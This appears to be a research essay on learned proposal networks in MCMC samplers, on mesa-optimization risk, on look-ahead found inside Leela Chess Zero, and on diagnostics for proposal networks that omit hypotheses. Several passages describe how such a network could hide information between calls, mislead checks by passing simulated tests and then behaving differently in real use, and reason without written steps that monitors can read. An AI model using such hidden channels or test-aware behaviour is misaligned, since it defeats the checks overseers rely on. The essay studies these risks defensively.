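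Penalizing computing time might also backfire. Hubinger and colleagues expect the penalty to make mesa-optimizers less likely, because training would work out useful rules in advance. But if a network did learn to search, the penalty could favour one that optimized a stand-in that was faster to compute than the intended objective.

Local proposals limit how much of the problem the network can plan over. Wang and colleagues generate block proposals with small networks that have two hidden layers. Each network chooses among the 512 settings of its nine variables and can't coordinate changes across the rest of the grid. This doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained their network on grids in which 5% of the probability-table entries were 0 or 1, and it came about equally close to the exact distribution on grids in which 80% were. Acceptance rates can also be high, but the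 sampler may need many more steps, as in the fever example.

A network without memory between calls must finish any search within one pass. Hubinger and colleagues argue that memory favours mesa-optimizers because it lets a network store intermediate results and continue later. Gu and colleagues compared proposal networks with and without recurrent memory on the standard problem of tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. Over 1,000 steps, the network without memory took 1.70 seconds and the one with memory took 2.67 seconds, though they warn that such timings are only a guide. In that problem, the ideal step-by-step proposal depends only on the previous hidden value and the new measurement. The program can supply both, so removing the memory need not reduce accuracy.

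Even a network without memory can have a channel between calls, because an MCMC program usually gives it the current candidate as input, which the network may have proposed earlier. In principle, the network could encode information for later calls in details of the candidate that hardly affect its score. Millidge describes the equivalent in language models, where one pass could hide information in the text for later passes to use. A designer can close this channel in MCMC by making proposals independent of the current candidate, but the network then has to propose a whole hypothesis at once, which becomes much harder as the number of variables grows.

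#### Stopping at a set acceptance rate

Another option is to stop training once the proposals are good enough. *Flow-based generative models for Markov chain Monte Carlo in lattice field theory* trained networks for grids from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14 points until the sampler accepted an average of 50% or 70% of proposals. In an independence sampler with acceptance rate *a*, the correlation between states *τ* steps apart is at least (1 − *a*)<sup>*τ*</sup>. Adding up these correlations shows that each independent sample takes at least (2 − *a*)/*a* proposals.

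| Acceptance rate | Minimum proposals per independent sample |
|---|---|
| 35% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 3.0 |
| 70% | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1.0 |

The number of proposals needed can be much higher if the sampler gets stuck in a few places, but the table suggests that the last improvements in acceptance bring little benefit. Further training of a network that reaches 50% acceptance could save at most two of every three proposals.

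The rule of training to a fixed acceptance rate is less effective at limiting internal search. In *Machine Learning and Variational Algorithms for Lattice Field Theory* (2021), networks for five targets needed between 2,000 and 100,000 rounds of training to reach a 35% acceptance rate. The rule therefore allows 50 times as much training on the hardest target as on the easiest, and internal search is likely to be most useful on hard targets. A fixed amount of training would avoid this, but the acceptance rate would then vary with the target.

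Lower acceptance on large problems can be tolerable. In *Stochastic Path Sampler For Lattice Field Theory* (2026), the acceptance rate fell from 60–76% to 45–62% as the lattice size grew from 16 to 64. By the same formula, the minimum number of proposals per independent sample rose from 1.6–2.3 to 2.2–3.4.

#### Limiting what the training signal contains

A ban on distillation stops the network from learning the loop's results directly. This does little harm where a program can simulate cases with known answers, as in the black-hole analyses, because training on those cases leads to the same ideal proposal. Gu and colleagues likewise trained their network for the tracking problem on simulated data. A ban does far more harm in games such as Go, where AlphaZero's policy learns its moves from the results of its own tree search. Without simulated cases or distillation, the designer of a sampler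 must rely mainly on the reverse KL, which risks mode collapse.

Designers can also avoid rewarding a network for what happens after it makes a suggestion. The black-hole networks were not rewarded for how astronomers used their answers, so this restriction would not change their training. But it does rule out training a network on whether its suggestions are later accepted or whether the search finally succeeds.

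Stopping the network from looking ahead within a single answer would reduce sample efficiency more. In the earlier power-sampling example with openings A and B, low-temperature sampling chooses an opening without accounting for its continuations. As a proposal, it would have a sample efficiency of 23%, compared with 100% for a network that took the continuations fully into account. Comparing continuations before choosing an opening is internal search, so preventing it here directly makes the proposals worse.

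Narrowing the range of cases should also help, since the toy model predicts more internal search as *N* grows. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training separate systems for restricted tasks. This would lose the computational savings of general networks such as Ko and Domke's, which handles many different statistical models without retraining.

### Letting the network search and checking its output

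A designer could instead accept some internal search and rely on the loop to check the results. If the sampler meets the conditions for correctness, its long-run output doesn't depend on how the network produced its proposals. By this argument, a hidden search inside a proposal network is less worrying than one inside a network that acts directly.

A reply to *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* makes the related argument that hard-coding the search gives the programmer more control over what the system optimizes. In a large network that has learned to search, it may be impossible to tell which weights represent the objective. The reply assumes the network doesn't develop a further search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues add that if the objective is a trained network, its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs remains uncertain. A sampler with a hand-written target avoids this problem, but one that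 relies on a network's local estimates may not.

Control over the objective matters more as the combined system becomes more capable. Millidge notes that a direct optimizer with enough compute can behave in ways arbitrarily different from its past behaviour. One reader of the essay worried most about close hybrids, in which a network suggests a few abstract plans and a direct optimizer chooses among them, because such a system could plan much further ahead than a search over thousands of detailed moves.

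The check also applies only to candidates the network proposes. The loop can reject a bad candidate, but it can't score a good one the network never proposes, and a short run may end before the sampler has corrected for a skewed selection of candidates.

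## What has been found inside networks that guide a search?

Researchers have found look-ahead inside the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that also runs an explicit tree search. In some difficult positions, the network represents its own later moves and uses them to choose the next one. So a network can plan internally even when it guides an explicit outer search. The studies don't show whether the outer search made such planning more or less likely, because they didn't compare the network with a matched one trained without search.

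### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Like AlphaZero, Leela uses a network to suggest moves and a search program to explore them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched the search off and studied the policy the network produces in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about a particular square. A slightly smaller version, playing without search, reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best humans.

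In one of the test puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line. They wanted positions that simple pattern recognition couldn't solve, so they dropped every puzzle in which a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's winning moves more than 10% probability. They also dropped puzzles in which Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, because there is no reason to expect a network that misses the solution to represent it. Of the rest, they kept only puzzles in which the weak network could predict the opponent's reply. About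 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

Their main method was activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a second version of the board with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoiled the winning move. They picked changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weak network's. They then ran Leela on the original board and, at one layer, replaced the activations on one square with those from the altered board. If the output changed a lot, that square held information important to Leela's choice. They measured the change in the log odds of the winning move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability Leela assigns to that move.

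Patching the follow-up square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, which would cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, leaving out the altered square and the square where the first move lands. The square that mattered most also changed with depth. In the knight puzzle, it was the altered square in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers, and g6, where the knight lands, in the late layers.

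This suggests that the network carries information from the follow-up back to the first move. Jenner and colleagues traced part of the route to one attention head, a component that copies information between squares. The head, L12H12, has a weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. Zeroing only the weight that carries information from the follow-up square to the first move's square lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together.

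Other heads seem to compute the effects of the follow-up. Jenner and colleagues found that the weights of 78 of the 360 heads match the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In the example, the rook heads could represent the check that a rook on h4 would give. When they blocked information leaving the follow-up square through the heads for the relevant piece, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

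They also trained a probe to identify the follow-up square from the network's activations. If *h<sub>y</sub>* is the list of activations on square *y*, and *a* is the square where the first move lands, the probe gives each square the probability

$$\Pr(y \mid a) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_a + c\big)$$

where training sets the matrices *U* and *V* and the constant *c*, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe was right 92% of the time on puzzles it hadn't trained on. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights was right 15% of the time, so the probe wasn't simply solving the puzzles itself.

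These figures come from a highly selected set of positions. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead everywhere, and they note that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Their filter also favoured sacrifices, in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The first move and the reply land on the same square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, against 47% of the original puzzles, and the effects were weaker when the two squares differed. The probe's accuracy also depends on this selection, because most chess positions don't have a single correct follow-up to predict.

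### Longer lines and alternative moves

Following one line of play is a limited kind of planning. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such comparison in the same network, and for look-ahead along longer lines. The study used the earlier puzzles for lines of three and five moves, counting both players' moves, and added 2,200 puzzles with lines of seven.

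The fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. Probes recovered the seventh move's square more often from this network than from a random one, but their accuracy was low, and Cruz places the limit of the look-ahead at about that distance. Some of the network's components seem to be reusable. L12H12 responds when a player moves to a square, the opponent captures there, and the player then moves somewhere else. It responds similarly whether this happens at the start of the line or two moves later.

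To test whether the network compares lines of play, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with its own follow-up. The network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The network's choice between the two moves therefore depended on what could happen later in both lines, which is a small form of internal search.

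The comparison is far more limited than the tree search that Leela runs outside the network. A search program has to examine the opponent's replies, but patching a reply's square had little effect on the network's choice when no other move in the line landed on that square. Probes could still recover those squares, so the information may affect the choice indirectly. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Cruz can't rule out that sophisticated pattern matching produces all these results.

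Even so, the findings are evidence about how much a fixed number of layers limits a network. Millidge's essay described the lack of recurrence and branching as the main obstacle to powerful internal search. Leela's network has no recurrence, yet it can follow a line of play for several moves and compare it with another. The obstacle may still limit longer searches, since the evidence of lookahead is weak by the seventh move.

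### When learned preferences override the look-ahead

A network can also look ahead correctly and then suggest the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read move probabilities from each layer of the same Leela network by switching off the contributions of all later layers. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles".

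They applied the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. To exclude lucky guesses, they required the full network to find the rest of the winning line after the first move. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. In one forced mate in two, the network gave the winning move a probability of only 5.8%.

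Signs of look-ahead still appeared in these positions, where Leela's output was wrong. The follow-up square had an unusually large effect on the output, and probes identified the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for the solved puzzles. Setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. These results address a worry about the original study, which included only positions where Leela found the right move.

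The moves that the network gave up and the ones it chose instead follow a pattern. In the forgotten puzzles, 87% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network's choice was a quiet move, without a capture or a check. To measure such preferences, Sandmann and colleagues used hand-written scores from the chess program Stockfish for features such as the safety of the king. If *c(s)* is the score of position *s*, *s<sub>m</sub>* the position after move *m*, and *π(m)* the probability the network gives that move, the network's preference for the feature is

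$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and the late layers increasingly favoured safe ones. Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations at layer 13 in the direction that put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

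This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but it may not fully explain them. With the same change, the network also solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than uncover earlier solutions. Puzzles usually reward aggressive play, so greater aggression alone could help. The late layers are also essential to the network's strength. In a tournament between policies read from different layers, the rating rose from 1,117 to 2,268 over the last three layers.

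The problem seems to lie in the training games rather than the training objective. Leela's policy, like AlphaZero's, learns to match the results of a tree search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of its visits. Training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution, but such positions probably never came up in its training games. Safe play usually worked in the games it did learn from, and the network also favoured safe moves in positions where they were wrong.

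With enough search, Leela's outer loop can correct the mistake and find the winning moves, but it needs more search than it would with move probabilities taken from the second-to-last layer. Sandmann and colleagues point out that a network used without search has no such correction. They also cite reports of similar behaviour in language models, where a correct answer is readable in the middle layers but false examples in the prompt lead the final layers to a wrong one.

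Finding a planning mechanism inside a proposal network is therefore not enough to predict the network's behaviour, because its proposals also depend on how later layers combine the plan with everything else the network has learned.

### Did the outer loop cause the look-ahead?

Leela's developers trained this network to predict the results of searches that an earlier Leela network had guided. This distillation favored look-ahead, but look-ahead would also help in other kinds of training that reward a network for finding the best move.

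The closest comparison is a chess network that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained in 2024 to play without a search program. Jenner and colleagues note that its architecture is similar to that of the Leela network they studied, and that it solves tactical puzzles about equally well. They suggest that it may also have learned to look ahead, but they didn't examine its activations.

Even if the network does look ahead, the comparison would settle only part of the question. Ruoss and colleagues trained it on evaluations by Stockfish, which relies heavily on search, so its training data came from an outer loop even though it plays without one. The Sokoban-playing networks are useful here because they learned to plan without any search program in training or in play.

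| Network | Search program during play | Search behind the training data | Planning found inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's policy network | Yes, in normal use | Yes | Yes |
| Ruoss and colleagues' chess network | No | Yes | Not examined |
| Sokoban players | No | No | Yes |

Internal planning can appear with an outer loop, as in Leela, or without one, as in the Sokoban networks. The size of the loop's effect is still unknown because the Sokoban networks are recurrent and play a different game. A better comparison would be to train chess networks of the same size on the same positions, some from search results and others only from game outcomes, and then apply the same patching tests to all of them.

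Training rewards Leela's policy for matching the search, not for the success of the whole system, so Leela is also not a direct test of whether explicit search makes internal search less useful.

### Optimization steps across a transformer's layers

Chess networks look ahead through a sequence of moves. Von Oswald and colleagues found that transformers trained to predict the next value in artificial sequences instead fit a small model to the sequence they were reading. The process resembles gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

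Suppose a sequence begins 1, 0.5, 0.25, and each number is a fixed multiple of the one before. To predict the next number, the network has to work out the multiple, which is 0.5 here but differs between sequences. In general, the values *s<sub>t</sub>* can be lists of numbers and the multiple a matrix *Φ*. The best *Φ* minimizes the squared error on the sequence so far:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{i+1} - \Phi s_i \rVert^2$$

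One step of gradient descent from a starting guess of zero changes the multiple to *η* × (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), where *η* is the step size. With *η* = 0.4, the new guess is 0.25 and the predicted next number is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, half the correct answer of 0.125.

A simplified attention layer can do this calculation in one go. The predicted value after one step is

$$\eta \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} s_{i+1}\,(s_i \cdot s_t)$$

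The layer compares the current value with each earlier one and adds up the values that followed them, weighted by similarity, so it doesn't need to represent the multiple explicitly.

Several layers can get closer to the best fit. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the extra layers first rescale the current value, and a single step then produces the result. In the example, the ideal rescaling divides 0.25 by 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, giving 0.2. Multiplying this by 0.625, the sum from the earlier step, gives exactly 0.125. A finite number of layers can only approximate this rescaling, but each layer improves the approximation.

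The construction proves that a transformer could work this way, so von Oswald and colleagues also looked for evidence that trained networks do. Their method requires each position to hold both the current value and the previous one, but the networks received only one value per position. In transformers with seven attention layers, a probe could recover the previous value almost perfectly after the first layer. They conclude that ordinary training to predict the next value had produced an optimization process inside the network.

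They call this process a mesa-optimizer, but it is a mild example of what Hubinger and colleagues warned about. Its objective, to reduce prediction error on the current sequence, is almost the same as the one its developers chose. It adjusts the parameters of a simple model and doesn't compare plans or choose actions. It may still be relevant to proposal networks in statistics, because a network that takes a dataset as input and proposes parameter values solves a similar fitting problem.

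Later researchers have been cautious about extending the result. Jenner and colleagues describe it as one of several interesting findings about small models trained for the purpose on tasks that a single simple algorithm can solve. They also consider this kind of learning quite different from look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues cite contrasting work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of a general algorithm. A network trained on a task that seems to need an algorithm may therefore not learn one.

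### Harder problems without written reasoning

Language models also guide explicit searches, for example in power sampling, and they can now do much more work before they write anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published test results on this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out its working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems this way if they would take such a student about 6 minutes or less. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

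*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) got a similar result in a separate test with a broader set of tasks, including puzzles and chains of look-ups. It estimated the length of task that the model completes half the time without written reasoning. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work, and possibly as short as 8 minutes or as long as an hour. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The same team had earlier predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

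Part of the growth in models' ability to reason without written steps seems to come from ordinary improvements in training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models do this better if they had a lower perplexity after their initial training on text, meaning that they predicted text better. Some changes to the architecture also helped. OpenAI's researchers call this ability an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect written reasoning to reveal less as models become more capable.

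These results don't show that the models search internally. The tests measure which problems a model can solve, and a model might solve a 40-minute problem by recognizing a shortcut that a student would miss. Testing for internal search would take experiments on the model's activations, like those on Leela.

They also may not show what a network with a fixed number of layers can do. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with more unwritten reasoning, and cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. If Astra is looped, some of its advantage may come from extra hidden iterations rather than from fitting more reasoning into a single pass through the layers.

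## Can a proposal network mislead a correct sampler, and would anyone notice?

In a run of practical length, the outer loop can score only the candidates the network proposes. If the network leaves out a probable hypothesis, the answer can be badly wrong while the usual diagnostics improve. Some checks can reveal the omission, but most work only on simulated cases or when someone already suspects what is missing.

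### A hypothesis that the network never proposes

In the three-hypothesis example, the target probabilities are 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C. Suppose a new network never proposes A, and proposes B and C with probabilities 0.375 and 0.625, the same ratio as in the original network. The last column shows a network that also omits A but matches the target's ratio of B to C.

| | Original network | Omits A | Omits A, matches B and C |
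|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run answer for A, B, C | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0%, 75%, 25% | 0%, 75%, 25% |
| Acceptance rate | 0.48 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Effective sample size per draw | 0.47 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Average estimate of *Z* | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With the network in the middle column, a sampler at B accepts every proposal of B and one in five proposals of C, which is 50% of the proposals it receives there. At C it accepts every proposal. It spends 75% of its time at B, so the overall acceptance rate is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625.

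The acceptance rate and the effective sample size depend on how even the importance weights are among the candidates the network proposes. A had by far the largest weight, so leaving it out makes the weights more even. Only the estimate of *Z* gets worse, and the user doesn't know that the true value is 0.1.

Many networks can in principle propose every hypothesis because their output layer never produces an exact zero. But suppose the network proposes A once in 10,000 draws. About 90% of runs of 1,000 draws will contain no A and will have a reported effective sample size of around 625. In a run that draws A once, that draw has about 94% of the weight, and the effective sample size drops to about 1.1. The effective sample size therefore reveals the problem only after the sampler has drawn A.

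*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) shows the same problem in a target with eight peaks and 16 unknowns. A proposal that exactly matched one peak had an effective sample size of about 0.99 per draw but missed 87% of the target. Networks trained with the reverse KL reached 0.91 to 0.97 while missing 78% to 87%. Xu also proves that any proposal within about 5% of the right relative probabilities wherever it proposes has an effective sample size of at least 0.82 per draw, however much of the target it misses.

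Training with the forward KL penalizes omissions only on average across simulated cases. If a network gives A a probability of one in a million in one case and otherwise matches the target, the forward KL for that case is about 7.6 nats, which is large. But if only one case in 100,000 has this problem, it adds less than 0.0001 nats to the average, so training will do little to correct it.

### Why evidence is easier to omit than to invent

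A network can easily make the sampler underestimate *Z*, but it can seldom make it overestimate *Z* by much. Let *Ẑ* be the estimate from one run. It is never negative, and its average is the sum of *γ(x)* over the hypotheses that the network can propose, which is at most *Z*. Runs in which *Ẑ* is at least *Z*/*δ* contribute at least *Z*/*δ* times their probability to that average, so

$$Z \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat Z] \;\ge\; \frac{Z}{\delta}\,\Pr\!\left(\hat Z \ge \frac{Z}{\delta}\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr\!\left(\hat Z \ge \frac{Z}{\delta}\right) \le \delta$$

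With *δ* = 0.01, at most one run in 100 overestimates *Z* by a factor of 100 or more. The proof doesn't assume that the network is accurate, so this limit applies even to a network trained to inflate the estimate. In the example where the network proposes A once in 10,000 draws, a run with a single draw gives an estimate of 600 if it draws A, which is 6,000 times the true value. This happens in one run in 10,000, which is within the formula's limit of one in 6,000.

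The protection requires the network to output its proposal probabilities correctly. If it outputs a tenth of the true values, every estimate is ten times too high. The protection also requires the user to choose in advance which run to report. If someone makes 100 runs and reports the highest estimate, the chance of a large overestimate can be up to 100 times greater.

No similar limit applies to underestimates. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) explain in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* that a program only has to find enough probable hypotheses to show that *Z* is at least a certain size, but it has to establish that there are no other probable hypotheses to show that *Z* is no larger.

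This protection doesn't carry over to posterior probabilities, because a posterior probability is a ratio. Suppose the hypotheses divide into those that answer a question "yes" and those that answer it "no". Then

$$\Pr(\text{yes}) = \frac{Z_{\text{yes}}}{Z_{\text{yes}} + Z_{\text{no}}}$$

Leaving out evidence for "no" shrinks the denominator and raises the probability of "yes". The results below assume that the true probability of "yes" is 1%.

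| Share of the evidence for "no" that the network omits | Reported probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

The program never overestimates the evidence for either answer here, but it still greatly overestimates the probability of "yes". A user would need an upper limit on the evidence for "no" to rule this out.

The prior sometimes provides an upper bound on *Z*. The probability of the findings is at most 1 under any hypothesis, so a hypothesis that the program hasn't scored adds at most its prior probability to *Z*. In the example, B and C contribute 0.04 and the unscored hypothesis, A, has a prior of 0.25, so *Z* is between 0.04 and 0.29, and the probability of B is between 10% and 75%. This range is wide, but it contains the true value of 30%. In a large problem, the program leaves almost all of the prior probability unscored, so the range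 is too wide to be useful.

### Chains that agree and weights that look stable

Statisticians often run several chains and check that they agree. If all the chains start from the network's own proposals, they will agree on 75% for B and 25% for C. A chain that starts at A never leaves, because the acceptance formula multiplies by the probability of proposing the reverse move, and the network never proposes A. If the network instead proposes A once in 10,000 draws, the chain stays at A for about 15,000 steps on average. A chain stuck at A while the others never go there is a clear warning, but someone has to think of starting a chain at A.

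Agreement between different algorithms doesn't prove that their estimates are correct either. Grosse and colleagues pass on an observation that seemingly very different methods can give nearly the same estimate of *Z* with high confidence and all be far from the true value.

Ciarella and colleagues suggest starting a local sampler from the network's samples and checking whether the average energy changes. This can expose a network that has learned only the low-energy part of a target with a huge number of regions, because the energy drifts upwards. The check fails for a magnet with two mirror-image states if the network has learned only the "mostly up" state, because both states have the same energy. The network's entropy is too low by log 2, or 0.69 nats, but with 100 spins that is less than 0.01 nats per spin.

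*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) describes a more sensitive check, which fits a standard curve for extreme values to the largest weights, about 95 of them in a run of 1,000 draws. The curve's shape parameter, *k*, estimates how likely much larger weights are. Below 0.5 the weights have a finite variance, and a value above 0.7 triggers a warning that the results are unreliable. The check can therefore indicate a risk of some large weights that haven't appeared yet, but only if they continue a pattern in those that have. In the example without A, the only weights are 0.08 and 0.016, and neither indicates that a larger one exists.

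Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, call the *k* diagnostic "a local diagnostic that will not detect unseen modes". Their example is a target with two narrow, distant peaks that hold 80% and 20% of the probability. A proposal that fits only one of the peaks has constant weights and a *k* of zero. They recommend starting from widely spread points to find the other peak. The diagnostic did work on a cancer dataset with 7,129 variables, where *k* was 9.8 and the approximation had missed a mode. They note that an approximation that misses a mode in one variable usually also fits poorly overall, which shows in the weights. The diagnostic is therefore most likely to fail to flag a network that fits part of the target very well.

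Samples from the target itself make a better test. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) distinguishes between estimating the effective sample size from the network's draws and from target samples. In the example, a single target sample of A would show that the network's true effective sample size is zero. But users rarely have target samples for real data.

### Tests on simulated cases

The hypothesis that produced a simulated case's findings is an exact sample from the posterior for that case. Simulation-based calibration uses this to test a sampler over many cases. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) run the sampler on each simulated dataset, calculate a quantity for the true hypothesis and for each draw, and rank the true value among the draws' values. If the sampler is correct, every rank is equally likely. In the example,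 the quantity could be 1 for A and 0 for the other hypotheses. A is true in 60% of simulated cases with the same two findings, but the sampler never returns it, so the true value ranks above every draw far too often.

The test is much weaker against rare omissions. If the network leaves out the true hypothesis in one case in 10,000, a test with 1,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of including such a case, and one unusual rank wouldn't stand out. The test also depends on which quantities are ranked. Earlier users ranked only the unknowns, and a sampler that ignores the data and returns the prior passes that test. Modrák and colleagues show that ranking quantities that also depend on the data, especially the likelihood, can expose this error. Calibration can't reveal a mismatch between the statistical model and reality.

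*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to the user's dataset. It simulates new data from hypotheses that are plausible given the real observations, instead of hypotheses drawn from the whole prior. This makes the test more relevant, but the plausible hypotheses come from the sampler being tested. If the network consistently omits A, then A is never the true answer in the simulated cases, and the sampler can pass.

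Users can also run a posterior predictive check, which tests whether the sampler's hypotheses reproduce the real data. In the example, hypotheses drawn from the correct posterior reproduce both findings 18% of the time, compared with 9.5% without A. A user who doesn't know the correct figure probably wouldn't be alarmed by 9.5%. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that this check is one of the few that can reveal a faulty simulator, but that passing it isn't enough to validate the results.

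Bidirectional Monte Carlo gives limits on *Z* from both sides. The ordinary estimate provides the lower limit. For the upper limit, the program takes an exact posterior sample *x* and computes *q(x)*/*γ(x)*, whose average is

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{\gamma(x)} \;=\; \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x:\,\pi(x)>0} q(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{Z}$$

By the earlier argument, this estimate of 1/*Z* is seldom much too high, so its reciprocal is seldom much too low. Suppose again that the network proposes A once in 10,000 draws. An exact sample of A gives an upper estimate of 0.06/0.0001 = 600, while an ordinary run that misses A gives about 0.04. The gap of 9.6 nats clearly shows that something is wrong. In practice, Grosse and colleagues move between the prior and the posterior in many small steps, which brings the limits closer together.

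The method needs an exact posterior sample, so it gives rigorous limits only for simulated data. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, extend it to real data indirectly. They estimate the model's hyperparameters from the real data, simulate data with those values, measure the sampler's accuracy on the simulated data, and check that the sampler behaves consistently on both datasets. They also prove that the average gap between the two limits, in nats, is at least the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences.

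All the tests on simulated data assume that the network treats real data the same way. The Captcha networks described earlier show that this assumption can fail. A network that had learned to tell tests from real use could also pass the tests and then omit hypotheses in real use.

### Searching for missing regions without the network

Xu solves this by searching the target separately. The program starts from many widely spread points and climbs from each to the nearest peak. It estimates each peak's probability from its height and width, then compares these estimates with where the network's proposals fall. On a target with 32 peaks, this method estimated the missing probability to within about 0.001, using 2.7% of the computation needed to train the network. A reference method that compared estimates of *Z* was less accurate, even with 2.8 times the training computation.

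Such a search can miss a peak too. If each start has a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching a particular peak, 1,024 starts will miss it 36% of the time, however much probability the peak holds. Xu tried the search on a cluster of 13 atoms with about 1,500 stable arrangements. Five searches with 6,000 starts each found between 413 and 446 of them. At the higher temperatures, the arrangements found in the first 500 starts held only 3% to 4% of the probability held by all those the full search found.

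More computation helps, but Xu proves that no finite number of evaluations can rule out missing probability, because a narrow peak could always lie far from every point the program has checked. The method also relies on the target's slope and curvature, so it doesn't apply directly to hypotheses such as lists of diseases or pieces of text.

### Adding candidates from other sources

A designer can draw a fixed share of the candidates from a broad distribution that the network doesn't control. If *φ* is the broad distribution and *α* is its share, the combined proposal is

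$$q_\alpha(x) = \alpha\,\varphi(x) + (1-\alpha)\,q(x)$$

This is called a defensive mixture. The proposal probability is never below *αφ(x)*, so no weight can exceed *π(x)*/(*αφ(x)*). *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) uses this argument to show that the weights are at most 1/*α* when the program can draw directly from the target. The program usually can't do this in Bayesian inference, but it can use the prior as the broad distribution. The table shows the effect of drawing 10% of candidates from the prior.

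| Network | Effective sample size per draw, network alone | With 10% from the prior | Long-run answer for A with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.99 | 60% |
| Original | 0.47 | 0.48 | 60% |
| Omits A | 0.625, but misleading | 0.07 | 60% |

If the network is good, the mixture reduces the effective sample size by at most 10%, because 90% of the draws still come from the network. If the network omits A, the measured effective sample size falls sharply, which correctly reflects how poor the network is.

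The protection is much weaker in large problems. If the omitted region has a prior probability of one in a million, a 10% share will reach it about once in ten million draws. A larger share would reach it sooner but waste more draws. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) derives an error bound with one term that grows as the share shrinks and another that grows as the share increases. The first term is smaller when the network is more accurate, so a more accurate network needs a smaller share.

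Designers can also combine several independently trained networks. Suppose half the draws come from the original network and half from the one that omits A. The way the program combines them affects the answer:

| Method | Long-run answer for A |
|---|---|
| Average the two networks' separate answers | 30% |
| Pool the draws, weighting each by its own network's proposal probability | 43% |
| Pool the draws, weighting each by the average of both proposal probabilities | 60% |

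*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes the last method, which covers every hypothesis that at least one of its networks proposes. The designer has to train every network, and each network has to calculate its probability of proposing every candidate, including those proposed by the others.

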